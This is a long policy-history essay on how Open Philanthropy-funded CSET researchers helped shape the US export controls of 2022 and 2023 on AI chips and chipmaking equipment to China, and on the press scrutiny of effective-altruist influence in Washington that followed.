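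Tarun Chhabra, who later helped design the October 2022 controls, co-wrote *Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues, 2020), a CSET report on working with allies on AI. Its third proposal was to exploit hardware chokepoints to keep China dependent on imported AI chips. The United States, Taiwan and South Korea would then agree on the terms for selling them. About 48% of Taiwan's exports of integrated circuits and 52% of South Korea's went to China, according to the report, so these allies could accept controlled sales much more easily than a general ban.

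Ben Buchanan, another CSET researcher who later joined the White House, took the argument to a wider audience in August 2020 with a Foreign Affairs article, *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*. He described AI as a product of data, algorithms and compute, and said policymakers neglected compute. He noted that the compute used in the largest AI projects had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. He thought China did well in data and algorithms, but it still imported 84% of its chips.

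Buchanan was more open than Flynn to restricting chips as well as chipmaking equipment. But he too worried that removing Western competition would help China's chip industry, and he thought limits on equipment might be the most promising option. He also warned that the opportunity to act was probably closing.

Khan kept to the original plan in a later policy paper, CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, which recommended refusing licences for advanced equipment by default while broadly permitting chip sales for peaceful uses. According to WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, some officials in the new administration decided in 2021 that keeping China dependent on imported chips was no longer enough and that they should cut off the chips themselves.

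Under the 2020 plan, Chinese AI companies could have bought the same chips as their American rivals. The plan would have done little at first to increase America's lead time in AI, but it would have preserved the ability to slow China later. CSET's early papers are therefore not solely responsible for any time the chip ban gained, or for its cutting off ordinary Chinese companies.

The plan was still hostile from Beijing's point of view. Khan and Flynn wanted to end China's hope of competing in advanced chip production for the foreseeable future. China's dependence on imported chips also gave the sellers leverage only if they might stop selling. A Chinese government that took this threat seriously would have wanted its own chip industry even while imports continued.

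### Findings that cut the other way

Some of CSET's work suggested that China's chip industry was weaker than it first appeared. Khan and Flynn compared raw fab capacity with a measure that gave more weight to advanced chips. Chinese firms had 15.2% of the world total on the raw measure, more than Japan's share, but only 3% on the weighted one. Their raw share at 16 nm and below was just 2.6%, and much of that capacity was only planned. China's SMIC also received state subsidies worth more than 40% of its revenue, compared with roughly 1% to 3% for Intel, Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC.

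These findings suggested that China was not about to overtake the United States in chips, but the authors used them to argue for acting soon. China's share of raw capacity had nearly doubled since 2007, and they thought its fabs might catch up if it kept importing machines. The controls could work only while China still needed foreign machines, so in this case evidence of China's weakness supported a tougher policy.

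Flynn's paper is a better example of CSET arguing for restraint. The Commerce Department had begun reviewing possible controls on emerging technologies in 2018, and AI was an obvious candidate. Flynn considered whether controls on software, algorithms, datasets, chips and equipment would stop each from spreading, and how they would harm the United States. He opposed new controls on general-purpose software, untrained algorithms and datasets without military uses. He argued that companies had already released most of the software, and that restrictions would drive away foreign researchers and worsen the government's poor relations with Silicon Valley.

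In another CSET piece, Remco Zwetsloot and Will Hunt argued that large new immigration restrictions would hamper efforts to bring advanced chipmaking back to the United States, because American chip companies depend on foreign workers. CSET therefore also published arguments against closing borders to Chinese and other foreign talent, but both pieces objected to restrictions mainly because they would weaken the United States. The pieces were about how to compete well and did not address Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry about treating AI as a competition in the first place.

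### How much of the work was about safety

The main chip papers contain little about AI safety. Khan's 2019 paper, Flynn's paper and their joint paper discuss topics such as weapons, surveillance, human rights and market share, but not people losing control of advanced AI. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* comes closer, with CSET arguing that if democracies controlled advanced chips, they could ensure the safe and ethical development of technologies that depend on them. CSET also warned that China might use such technologies in destabilising ways, for example by starting arms races. The first argument assumes that American and allied developers would be careful.

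*Agile Alliances* was more mixed. Imbrie and colleagues surveyed allied officials, analysed national AI strategies and compared how exposed countries were to technology transfer to China. Three of their ten proposals were defensive, covering technical secrets, foreign investment and chips. Another three dealt fairly directly with safety: common standards for AI in military systems, joint research that included ways to verify safety-critical systems, and international rules for testing AI. Most of the officials surveyed also saw a need for international coordination on military AI. But safety here mostly meant reliability, which is only part of preventing a catastrophe.

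CSET's researchers also studied cooperation. Muehlhauser included a 2019 paper by Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania on ways to cooperate on AI in a list of work that he suspected had improved the prospects for advanced AI. The list also included Khan's analysis of chip supply chains. He presumed each item had helped only very slightly, and was usually not certain that it had helped at all.

Muehlhauser said a grantee didn't need to share the foundation's concern about "transformative AI", which he defined as software with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. The foundation would pay for work on more immediate problems if that work had a decent chance of improving the eventual outcome. So CSET wasn't breaking an agreement when it published chip papers that barely mentioned safety. The foundation's Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen later wrote in *Our Approach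 to AI Safety and Security* that it had deliberately given grantees freedom and funded people who disagreed about the risks.

The best argument that the chip research helped safety is that governments learned from it which companies and machines the whole AI industry depended on. Officials would need that knowledge to set up an international chip register or enforce a treaty with China, as well as to impose export controls. In its early recommendations, CSET mainly proposed using it to preserve an American and allied advantage.

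## 2021–2022: from research papers to export rules

In 2021, several of CSET's researchers joined the Biden administration, where they could act on their own recommendations. Over the next two years they helped expand a plan to deny China chipmaking machines into a rule that also denied it the best AI chips. BIS issued the rule on 7 October 2022 and had to tighten it a year later, after Nvidia designed a chip for China that fell just outside the limits.

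### From CSET to the White House

Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Saif Khan went from CSET to White House jobs, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. Chhabra became senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president. Buchanan held several posts, including special adviser on AI. Matheny left in July 2022 to run RAND, three months before the rule came out.

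Chris McGuire came from the National Security Commission on AI, where he had led research. Congress had set up the commission to study how AI could strengthen American security, and in 2021 it recommended export controls on China in a 750-page report. Matheny had been a member of the commission, so its advice was not fully independent of CSET's. Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that CSET and the commission were the two most influential institutions outside government on this policy.

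The group began working on controls for chipmaking equipment as early as the presidential transition. Chhabra then had to win over the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments. Several former officials described him as a key architect of the policy.

In a late 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan recalled that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the group a lot of freedom while most of the government was busy with the pandemic, Afghanistan and Ukraine. Buchanan said they had worked out the theory in 2019 and 2020, but getting the government to act was slow. In one meeting, someone told "Professor Buchanan" that he had worked out the theory but they were now dealing with practice.

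### Why officials decided to cut off the chips

The Biden administration followed CSET's 2020 plan in denying China chipmaking machines, but dropped the plan's idea of keeping China dependent on imported chips.

Chhabra gave his reasons in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, recorded in September 2025. He thought the first Trump administration's actions against Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese telecoms firm, had already taught Beijing not to rely on American technology. He also said that China usually buys a technology until it can make its own, then pushes out the American supplier and competes for the world market. If China was going to build its own chip industry whether or not it could buy American chips, the United States could at least keep the best ones from it until it succeeded.

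This argument is reasonable but doesn't explain the timing. The Trump administration acted against ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019, yet Chhabra still recommended dependence in 2020, when he co-wrote *Agile Alliances*.

Buchanan's account helps to fill the gap. In 2020, Dario Amodei and other researchers published a paper on "scaling laws", which found that language models improve predictably as developers use more compute, more data and larger models. In May 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a much larger model than its predecessor. If more compute reliably produces better AI, selling chips gives a rival more than the 2020 plan assumed. The Trump administration also showed in 2020 that it could block sales of chips made in Taiwan, which made a ban more practical. But Khan kept to the 2020 plan in a January 2021 CSET paper. The decision to cut off the chips therefore seems to have come from officials,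 some of them former CSET staff, and not from CSET's published research.

Sullivan announced in a speech on 16 September 2022 that it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips, and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). Chhabra later argued that the old approach became popular only in the 1990s, after the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no major rival planning to fight it. He said the West had not tried to keep the Soviet Union just two generations behind.

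Two weeks after the speech, Chhabra explained in Brookings' *Global China* (2022) how officials chose what to restrict. They looked for technologies that a country could not quickly copy and wanted to avoid controls that would just shift sales to foreign competitors. He singled out chipmaking equipment as very hard to reproduce. Flynn had made much the same argument at CSET in 2020.

Biden approved the controls by early 2022, but told his staff to keep them narrow and "surgical". Buchanan's view was "always maximalist", but he accepted that Sullivan had to balance other concerns. Talks with Japan and the Netherlands were going slowly, and Nvidia was about to start full production of its H100 chip. Officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it.

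In August, China held large military exercises around Taiwan after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island. A former official told The Wire China that the controls were not a response to the exercises, but that the exercises made the need for speed clearer. That month the administration privately told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, to China. The restrictions became public on 1 September, as CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* recounts, and the full rule followed five weeks later. The United States acted without Japan and the Netherlands, which agreed in January 2023 to follow.

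### What the October 2022 rule restricted

The main text is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). For chips, it set two limits, and a chip needed a licence for China only if it reached both:

1. **Processing performance of 4,800 or more.** To get this figure, an exporter multiplies the trillions of operations the chip can do each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. A chip reaches the limit with 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 600 trillion 8-bit ones.
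2. **Interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes a second or more.** This is the rate at which the chip exchanges data with other chips, counting both directions.

Interconnect speed matters because developers split a large training run across thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging results. A fast chip with slow connections spends more of its time idle. The limit on interconnect speed also spared the fastest gaming chips, which have slower connections. BIS expected the chip controls to produce about 1,600 extra licence applications a year, and it would refuse most of them by default.

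A separate control covered supercomputers. Exporters needed a licence for many chips and parts if they knew a buyer would use them in a Chinese machine that could perform at least 100 million billion 64-bit operations a second and fit within 41,600 cubic feet.

BIS added certain advanced chipmaking machines to its control list. It also required a licence for any item under its jurisdiction, even an ordinary one, if the exporter knew it would help to make advanced chips at a factory in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) defines these chips as processors made at 16 or 14 nm or below with three-dimensional transistors, and the more advanced versions of two kinds of memory chip. BIS would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories but would consider licences for multinationals'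 factories case by case. It also restricted items that China could use to build its own chipmaking machines.

Khan and Flynn's proposal would eventually have ended all of China's chip production at 45 nm and below. The administration therefore restricted chipmaking machines less than CSET's researchers had recommended, though it restricted chips much more.

BIS also restricted "US persons", a term that includes American citizens, permanent residents and companies. They now had to get a licence to ship, service or help supply items for advanced chipmaking in China, even if the items were outside American jurisdiction. An American engineer, for example, needed a licence to repair a foreign-made machine at an advanced Chinese factory. BIS relied on its power to stop Americans from supporting weapons of mass destruction. It argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry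 made it hard to tell which chips would end up in weapons.

The last major part was the foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to goods made abroad. For advanced chips, it works through three questions:

1. Did the manufacturer make the item directly with certain American technology or software, or in a plant that depends on equipment derived from them?
2. Is the item a chip above the limits, or one of the other products the rule covers?
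3. Does the seller know that it is going to China?

If the answer to all three is yes, the seller needs an American licence even if the item never enters the United States. TSMC uses American technology, so a Chinese company couldn't avoid the ban by designing a chip as powerful as Nvidia's and ordering it from Taiwan. Two other versions of the rule covered supercomputers and 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List.

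Officials had settled on this approach by the end of 2021. According to The Wire China, Sullivan asked at a Christmas party that year why they shouldn't also use it against Russia, which was massing troops near Ukraine, if they planned to use it against China. The administration did so after Russia invaded two months later. But it did not use the same power to ban all foreign chipmaking machines from China. Buchanan called such a ban the more aggressive option and said he would have liked to do more, and faster.

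### The A100, the A800 and the 2023 revision

Nvidia's specifications for the A100 list 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, which is 4% above the limit. The interconnect speed is 600 gigabytes a second, exactly at the limit, so the chip needed a licence.

Nvidia then made the A800 for Chinese customers. It had the same processing performance as the A100 but an interconnect speed of 400 gigabytes a second. The rules restricted only chips that reached both the performance and interconnect limits, so Nvidia could sell the A800 in China without a licence. It later made a similar version of the H100, called the H800.

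The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published in October and in force from 17 November. BIS had learned that some chips outside the original limits were nearly as good for training AI models as the restricted ones. It therefore removed interconnect speed from the test, so any data-centre chip with a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more now needed a licence. For these chips, this measure gives the same figure as the earlier calculation. The A800 scored 4,992, so it now needed a licence.

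With that change alone, Nvidia could have sold China a larger number of weaker chips. BIS therefore added a measure called performance density, the processing score divided by the area of the chip's advanced silicon in square millimetres. A data-centre chip that scored only 1,600 now fell under the strictest controls if its density was at least 5.92.

The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 6.04. Suppose Nvidia had cut the design in half. Each half would have scored 2,496, well below 4,800, but its density would still have been 6.04:

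| Data-centre chip | Processing score | Interconnect (GB/s) | Density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.04 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.04 | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| Imaginary half of an A100 | 2,496 | 600 or less | 6.04 | No licence needed | Licence needed |

BIS also created a second tier for somewhat weaker data-centre chips. A company could sell these to China if it notified BIS in advance and the government did not object within 25 days. Nvidia later designed the H20 to fit below both tiers.

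Buchanan said that, given another chance, the group would have used performance density in 2022. For about a year, the mistake let Chinese developers legally buy a chip that calculated as fast as the A100, so any lead time from the chip ban can hardly have begun before late 2023.

Officials argued for months over the corrected limits. The Commerce Department wanted to let Nvidia sell a chip that one person described to The Wire China as "basically equivalent" to the A800, but the other three departments and the White House refused.

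BIS also replied to public comments in the 2023 document, including some about the dangers that CSET had raised in 2020. One commenter wrote that the controls had given China's own suppliers a significant boost. BIS accepted that Chinese firms might try to fill gaps in the market, but said it had targeted essential items that China did not make. It responded to a warning about retaliation by saying that such concerns could not deter it from protecting national security.

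### How much the think tanks caused

Some of the researchers helped make the policy, which is the best evidence that their research mattered. They had the president's approval by early 2022, months before the release of OpenAI's ChatGPT made AI a concern for the rest of Washington. A former Commerce official told The Wire China that Chhabra arrived with a clear purpose and stretched existing law as far as it would go.

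But much of this evidence comes from people describing what they see as their own success, or from unnamed colleagues. The controls also have at least three other explanations.

The first Trump administration had already begun using export controls against Chinese technology companies. It put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, but many suppliers kept selling to Huawei on the grounds that goods made abroad were not American exports. In 2020 the administration therefore used the foreign direct product rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. It also put SMIC on the Entity List, having already pressed the Netherlands over ASML's most advanced machines. McGuire credited the administration with showing that Washington had the legal tools to cut China off.

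These measures made further controls likely whoever won the 2020 election, but they targeted particular companies and the most advanced machines. None limited how much computing power an ordinary Chinese company could buy for AI. CSET and the commission probably made the most difference on this point, because they had spent two years connecting AI to particular chips and machines.

Another explanation is that officials were worried about China's military. BIS justified the rule by citing China's use of advanced computing for nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles, intelligence and surveillance. China's exercises around Taiwan also made officials more willing to act. Officials didn't need think-tank research to know that China was modernising its forces. Military concerns could explain why they wanted new restrictions in 2022, but not why they chose to restrict chips for training AI.

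The Commerce Department's own work is the third. Its officials wrote the rule, and BIS presented it as part of a review of China policy that its head, Alan Estevez, had announced in July 2022. However, the dispute over the A800 suggests that Commerce would have chosen weaker limits on its own. If so, the White House group changed the result, though with support from the Defense, Energy and State Departments.

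The effect of Open Philanthropy's money is harder to establish. Buchanan had been studying AI since about 2014, and Chhabra had ties to Brookings, so both might well have joined the administration without it. The money probably made more difference to Khan, who did his detailed work on the chip supply chain at CSET. CSET also brought these people together before they entered government, as Open Philanthropy had hoped.

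On this evidence, the safety-funded work probably brought forward the controls on AI chips and helped officials choose their targets, but it was not the main cause of Washington's turn against China. After ChatGPT, any administration would have had more reason to notice that compute mattered. If similar controls would have followed in 2023 or 2024 anyway, the funders deserve credit or blame for only a year or two of policy.

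### What the officials feared

Buchanan and Chhabra give slightly different accounts of how advanced AI influenced their thinking. Buchanan said the scaling laws and GPT-3 had convinced the group that compute was vital. But he also said the controls made sense even without a belief in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The group had justified the controls by citing existing uses of the chips, including nuclear weapons work and code-breaking, and he maintained that everything in that justification was true.

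Chhabra put more weight on AI. He told ChinaTalk that the development of language models was "a big focus" in 2022, and that nuclear modelling was just the easiest use for people to understand. He accepted that weapons designers use such chips, but not on a scale that export controls would much affect. When he said this, he was working for Anthropic, which supports strict controls, and language models had become far more important since 2022, so he may have remembered them as more central than they were.

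The technical limits in the 2022 rule partly support Chhabra's account. Nuclear weapons simulations usually need very precise arithmetic, and BIS measured supercomputers by their speed with 64-bit and 32-bit numbers. The A100 crossed the limit for single chips only because of its speed with the shorter numbers that developers use to train AI. If officials had cared only about weapons simulations, the supercomputer control would have covered most of what they needed.

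Others suspect a commercial motive. Dean Ball, a lead writer of the second Trump administration's AI plan, told The Wire China that the military argument was a "nice lie" and that the controls were really about economic competition. He reasoned that the Chinese army would get the chips it needed anyway. BIS denied in 2023 that it had imposed the controls to protect American trade.

Fear of powerful AI in China's hands can overlap with concern for AI safety, but the two are different. In 2023 BIS warned that the most advanced AI models could help China design weapons of mass destruction, which is one of the catastrophic misuses that safety donors worry about. But BIS was concerned with misuse by China and its military, and its stated reasons for the two rules do not include accidents or loss of control, which could also happen in an American laboratory.

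BIS came closest to making a broader safety argument when it replied only "BIS agrees" to a member of the public who had written that unmonitored AI and supercomputers might fall into the wrong hands and threaten the whole world.

In his speech, Sullivan listed AI among the technologies in which the United States had to lead, and proposed more investment, more skilled immigrants and closer alliances to help it do so. He did not mention any danger from AI itself. Even Buchanan, who later stressed that a lead only provides time, talked mainly about using that time to bring AI into defence and intelligence work. Some officials may have hoped privately that a longer lead would let American companies be more careful, but neither the speech nor the rules included a request for more care.

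## 2023: the press examines effective altruist influence in Washington

In 2023, after ChatGPT made AI an urgent subject in Congress, journalists began to investigate how much Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism movement influenced American policy. In May, the socialist magazine Jacobin accused the movement of helping bring about the October 2022 chip controls. In October, Politico, which covers Washington, began a series on Open Philanthropy's money and the people it supported in government.

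The critics in Politico's reporting mostly thought that the foundation's network distracted lawmakers from AI's present harms and favoured the largest AI companies, while Jacobin argued that the network was too hostile to China. Jacobin's criticism bears more directly on whether the China research hurt safety. Politico's reporting is also relevant, because a lead over China does little for safety if nobody is willing to restrain the American companies that hold it.

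### The Horizon fellowships

Brendan Bordelon's first Politico article, on 13 October 2023, was largely about the Horizon fellowship, which places people who know about AI or biotechnology in government offices and think tanks. Its founder, Remco Zwetsloot, had helped launch CSET, where he had found it risky to hire technical experts without policy experience. He knew of few programmes that could train them.

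The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), an interview with Zwetsloot, explains how Horizon's fellowship works. Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks and then talk to possible hosts. If a fellow and a host choose each other, Horizon pays the fellow to work there for a year or two. Most fellows earned $105,000 a year, and recent graduates earned $70,000. Horizon kept the pay well below what technology companies offer because it wanted people who would later accept a government salary.

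The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay people who work in Congress or federal agencies. A senator's office can therefore take on an AI expert without paying a salary.

Open Philanthropy incubated the programme and gave almost $3 million for the first class, in 2022. It published the names and placements of all 15 fellows. Ten worked on AI and five on biosecurity. Ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to the Senate. One of the Senate fellows, who worked for Martin Heinrich, had come from Nvidia. None of the placement descriptions mentions China or export controls, and one fellow joined a project on fairness in government technology. The first class is therefore weak evidence for the claims of either Politico's critics or Jacobin.

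Horizon then became a separate nonprofit. Its second class had 20 fellows, according to *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*, a call for applicants to the third class.

### What Politico found, and what its critics feared

By October 2023, Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington, according to Lazzaro's Fortune article *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023). Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, whom Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was relying on to help write AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. So did Richard Blumenthal, a senior member of the Judiciary Committee, which had recently proposed licensing AI developers. His fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Defense, State and Homeland Security Departments and for two congressional committees involved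 in AI rules.

The foundation had published the first fellows' names and offices, so Lazzaro went too far in calling this influence covert. But voters would have had little reason to look them up, and a senator's constituents might reasonably want to know who pays the senator's staff.

The reporting is strongest on money and placements. It is much harder to know what the fellows changed. A senator who wants an AI expert may already have firm views on AI, in which case the expert mainly helps carry them out. The amounts were also small by Washington's standards. Lazzaro noted that five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. But a fellow inside an office can do things a lobbyist can't, such as help draft a bill, so the comparison probably understates the fellows' influence.

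Critics quoted in Politico thought the fellows would push lawmakers to focus on remote dangers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, complained of an effort to make long-term risk the only thing anyone should care about, and asked how likely those dangers were. Zwetsloot replied in the Chronicle interview that Horizon takes no policy positions and that fellows and their hosts choose the work. One fellow was studying how to audit AI tools for equity.

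This is mostly a disagreement about which harms deserve attention, and it has little bearing on the China research. Someone who thinks advanced AI could kill millions of people would be pleased if Congress spent more time on that danger. The China research could have increased or reduced the danger whether or not Congress neglected biased hiring software.

Some critics in Politico's article made a more relevant complaint, that licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competition. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy answered that rules for the most powerful models would impose extra costs on those companies and spare start-ups and independent researchers, whose systems were less dangerous. Venkatasubramanian disagreed, and thought any limit on who could work on risky AI would put today's leaders in "pole position". Both could be right, because a rule that applies only to very large models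 costs a small company nothing at first but could become an obstacle once the company tries to catch up.

For the China question, it matters most whether people supported by safety donors were independent enough of the American labs to slow them down, and there were reasons to doubt that they were. Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Holden Karnofsky had sat on OpenAI's board and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. One effective altruist who discussed the article online thought it was entirely fair to raise such ties, but guessed that other industries' foundations and lobbyists would look no better.

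Zwetsloot argued that people who have worked at a large AI company don't necessarily support it, and that some become quite critical of what they saw there. That is true of individuals, but it is still awkward for a donor with interests in AI companies to pay for advice on how to regulate them.

Zwetsloot also told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the relationship with Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off," even while the foundation was incubating the project. Yet the foundation had presented the first class as its own Technology Policy Fellowship. Horizon also refuses money from donors who want the fellowship to produce particular policies. This rule guards against donors dictating policy, but Open Philanthropy had never needed to do that to have an effect. At CSET, it had hoped that well-chosen people would go on to important jobs, and some of them helped design the chip controls.

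### The grants to think tanks

Politico also looked at Open Philanthropy's grants to research institutes, including more than $100 million to CSET. The newer grants were smaller, but two of the recipients were already well established in defence policy.

RAND received two gifts in 2023, both to be spent at the discretion of its chief executive, Jason Matheny, who had founded CSET. The first was $5.5 million in April, according to *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* by Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna pay for much of this work. Matheny used the money for a training programme and a fund for research on emerging technology and security. In October, a year after the first chip controls, the donors added to their funding for research on China with a second gift of $10.5 million. It went to several projects, including a new centre for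 the study of China, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*.

Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* records a grant of about $5.1 million over three years to CNAS, starting in July 2022. CNAS had previously received money for outreach about a single report. The larger grant makes it reasonable to count CNAS's AI work as safety-funded, though the grant's brief description mentions AI policy and governance, not China.

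A week after Bordelon's article, Semafor published *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023), which described a group of institutes that had appeared in recent months. Most had links to effective altruism. Some wanted limits on the development of advanced models, and some wanted stricter controls on chip exports to China. The article was a useful addition because it presented domestic rules and export controls as aims of the same circle of organisations.

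One of the new groups, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), got its money from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy the year before to study AI governance. A person familiar with the matter told Matsakis that IAPS was coordinating with CNAS. Neither institute answered her request for comment, and she did not report what they were coordinating on.

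Some of the other groups had different funders. The entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend was funding Americans for Responsible Innovation himself, and the AI Policy Institute had started with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance. Matsakis put Open Philanthropy's total spending on harms from future AI at more than $330 million, a figure that included work outside Washington.

Her criticism resembled that of Politico's sources. She thought these groups belonged to one ideological tradition and that lawmakers needed to hear from people outside it. She did not argue that the push for chip controls was making conflict with China more likely.

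### RAND, Biden's AI order and the second round of chip controls

In December 2023, Bordelon reported that RAND had played a large part in President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October. Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee later drew on this reporting in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). They wrote that Politico had found that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in writing Section 4, on safety. They also wrote that the order included all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made to Congress in September 2023.

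RAND described its role more modestly. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) reports that a spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, described RAND's purpose as doing research and sharing it. RAND also told Politico that it had provided initial recommendations for some of the order's provisions. An AI researcher objected that RAND had become an "influence operation" by being the first to recommend key provisions instead of helping the administration with its own priorities. The conservative site Liberty Nation repeated the phrase.

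RAND conceded the main factual point, that some of the order began as its recommendations. People still dispute whether this was wrong. Governments often ask think tanks for drafts, but the objection is stronger when a donor pays the think tank to work on the same subject and has ties to companies that the policy will affect. In September 2023, Anthropic had named Matheny as one of the first five trustees of the body that oversees it.

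The story helps the defenders of the safety-funded work in the dispute about China. Section 4 of the order required American developers to report on their most powerful models and share the results of safety tests. RAND's staff would have had no reason to propose that if they had cared only about beating China. A reporting requirement doesn't make anyone slow down, and this one lasted only until Trump revoked the order. But it shows that part of the network was trying to put obligations on American companies while the administration was restricting Chinese ones.

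At an internal meeting in October 2023, Matheny told RAND staff that RAND's analyses had informed both the coming executive action and new export controls, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025). BIS published revised chip rules that month, closing the gap that had allowed Nvidia to sell the A800.

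Matheny's remark is therefore good evidence that a safety-funded institute had some influence on the second round of controls as well as the first. But leaders have an incentive to tell staff that their work mattered, and Matheny didn't say which analyses he meant or what officials took from them. RAND also has many other funders. Open Philanthropy's April gift created a fund for this kind of research, but nothing published shows that the fund paid for these studies.

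### Jacobin's charge

Jacob Davis had made a different case in May, in Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023). Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and many effective altruists who work on AI hold it. Davis argued that longtermists feared what authoritarian governments would do with advanced AI and had pressed the White House for years to be more aggressive towards China. He thought they had been key players in the October 2022 controls, which other commentators had attributed to ordinary protectionism and hostility to China.

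Davis relied on public records. The National Security Commission on AI, which included Matheny, had recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. Matheny had urged Congress in 2020 to control exports of chipmaking machines, and Saif Khan had made a similar case to the Senate in 2021 before joining the National Security Council. Davis also thought the official justification for the controls, with its references to weapons design and surveillance, sounded like a CSET paper.

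Davis was largely right about the people involved. Later interviews with officials confirmed that a group from CSET and the commission was central to the policy. The similar language is weaker evidence, since the military had its own worries about China.

In February 2024, Davis went further in Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, writing that the controls gave every sign of having been "carefully directed" by CSET. The documents don't support this for the controls on chips. CSET's papers had recommended selling China chips for peaceful commercial use, and Matheny's 2020 testimony was about chipmaking machines. The commission's two-generation lead was close to the approach that Jake Sullivan rejected in 2022 as no longer enough. Davis had good evidence that former CSET staff helped shape the policy, but took it as evidence that CSET had planned all of the controls.

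Effective altruists debated the first article, *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, in a post of the same title on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The commenter who replied in most detail disputed Davis's claim that the controls had damaged supply chains and world markets. The commenter argued that China had perhaps 10% of the chip market or less, that the rules did not stop other countries from making chips, and that most factories were running below capacity because demand was weak. The commenter also thought it was wrong to call the controls a failure, and expected the gap between the best chips and those China could legally buy to grow.

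But the same reader accepted that CSET had contributed a great deal to the controls and that rising tension with China was "fairly concerning". The reader thought that whether CSET's contribution had looked like a good idea at the time depended on one's view of the risk from AI. So the two sides agreed on more than the article's hostile tone would suggest, and differed mainly over whether the tension was worth accepting.

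Other readers argued about whether Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who had chaired the commission, was really a longtermist. Some thought Davis had applied the label to anyone who worried about AI. Another reader warned against this defence, arguing that if people influenced by longtermism kept doing harmful things, the movement should ask whether its ideas tended to cause harm, instead of deciding each time that the person didn't belong. Similarly, a foundation that takes credit for the careers it helped to start can't disown them when the policy turns out badly.

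Davis complained in the second article that American critics of effective altruism had focused mainly on domestic problems, such as racist or sexist assumptions in AI systems, and had missed the most dangerous part. This is a fair criticism of the 2023 coverage, because if safety money had helped start a hostile competition in advanced AI, that would matter far more to the donors' own goals than whether senators heard too little about bias.

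Still, Davis's argument is mostly about peace between the two countries. The forum readers who worried about tension gave no example of an agreement that was lost, or a developer that took less care, because of the controls.

### Fellows who worked on export controls

The Washington Examiner, a conservative newspaper, combined the two lines of attack in November 2025. Robert Schmad found two profiles on Horizon's website that mentioned export controls. One fellow had supported export control work at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The other, a data scientist, went to BIS and studied whether export controls could reduce the combined risks of AI and biology. Both received offers to stay in government.

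The fellow at BIS studied a catastrophic risk that safety donors care about, which suggests that at least one person was examining export controls as a safety measure inside the agency that writes them. But the fellow's work was a research project, and Schmad did not report that BIS changed any rule because of it.

Schmad also pointed to Jim Banks, a Republican senator who had hosted a Horizon fellow. Banks's office and that of Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, had written joint letters about Nvidia's dealings with China, and Banks had introduced a bill to give American customers priority for the best chips. The Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill and got no answer. The fellow's placement in Banks's office is a reason to ask, but it doesn't show that the fellow helped with the bill.

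Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought it was improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder had an interest. Horizon replied that its fellows and donors spanned the political spectrum and that the host organisation decided what each fellow worked on. It had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. A person close to Horizon said the fellows disagreed about export controls, and some had published essays against the more apocalyptic claims about AI.

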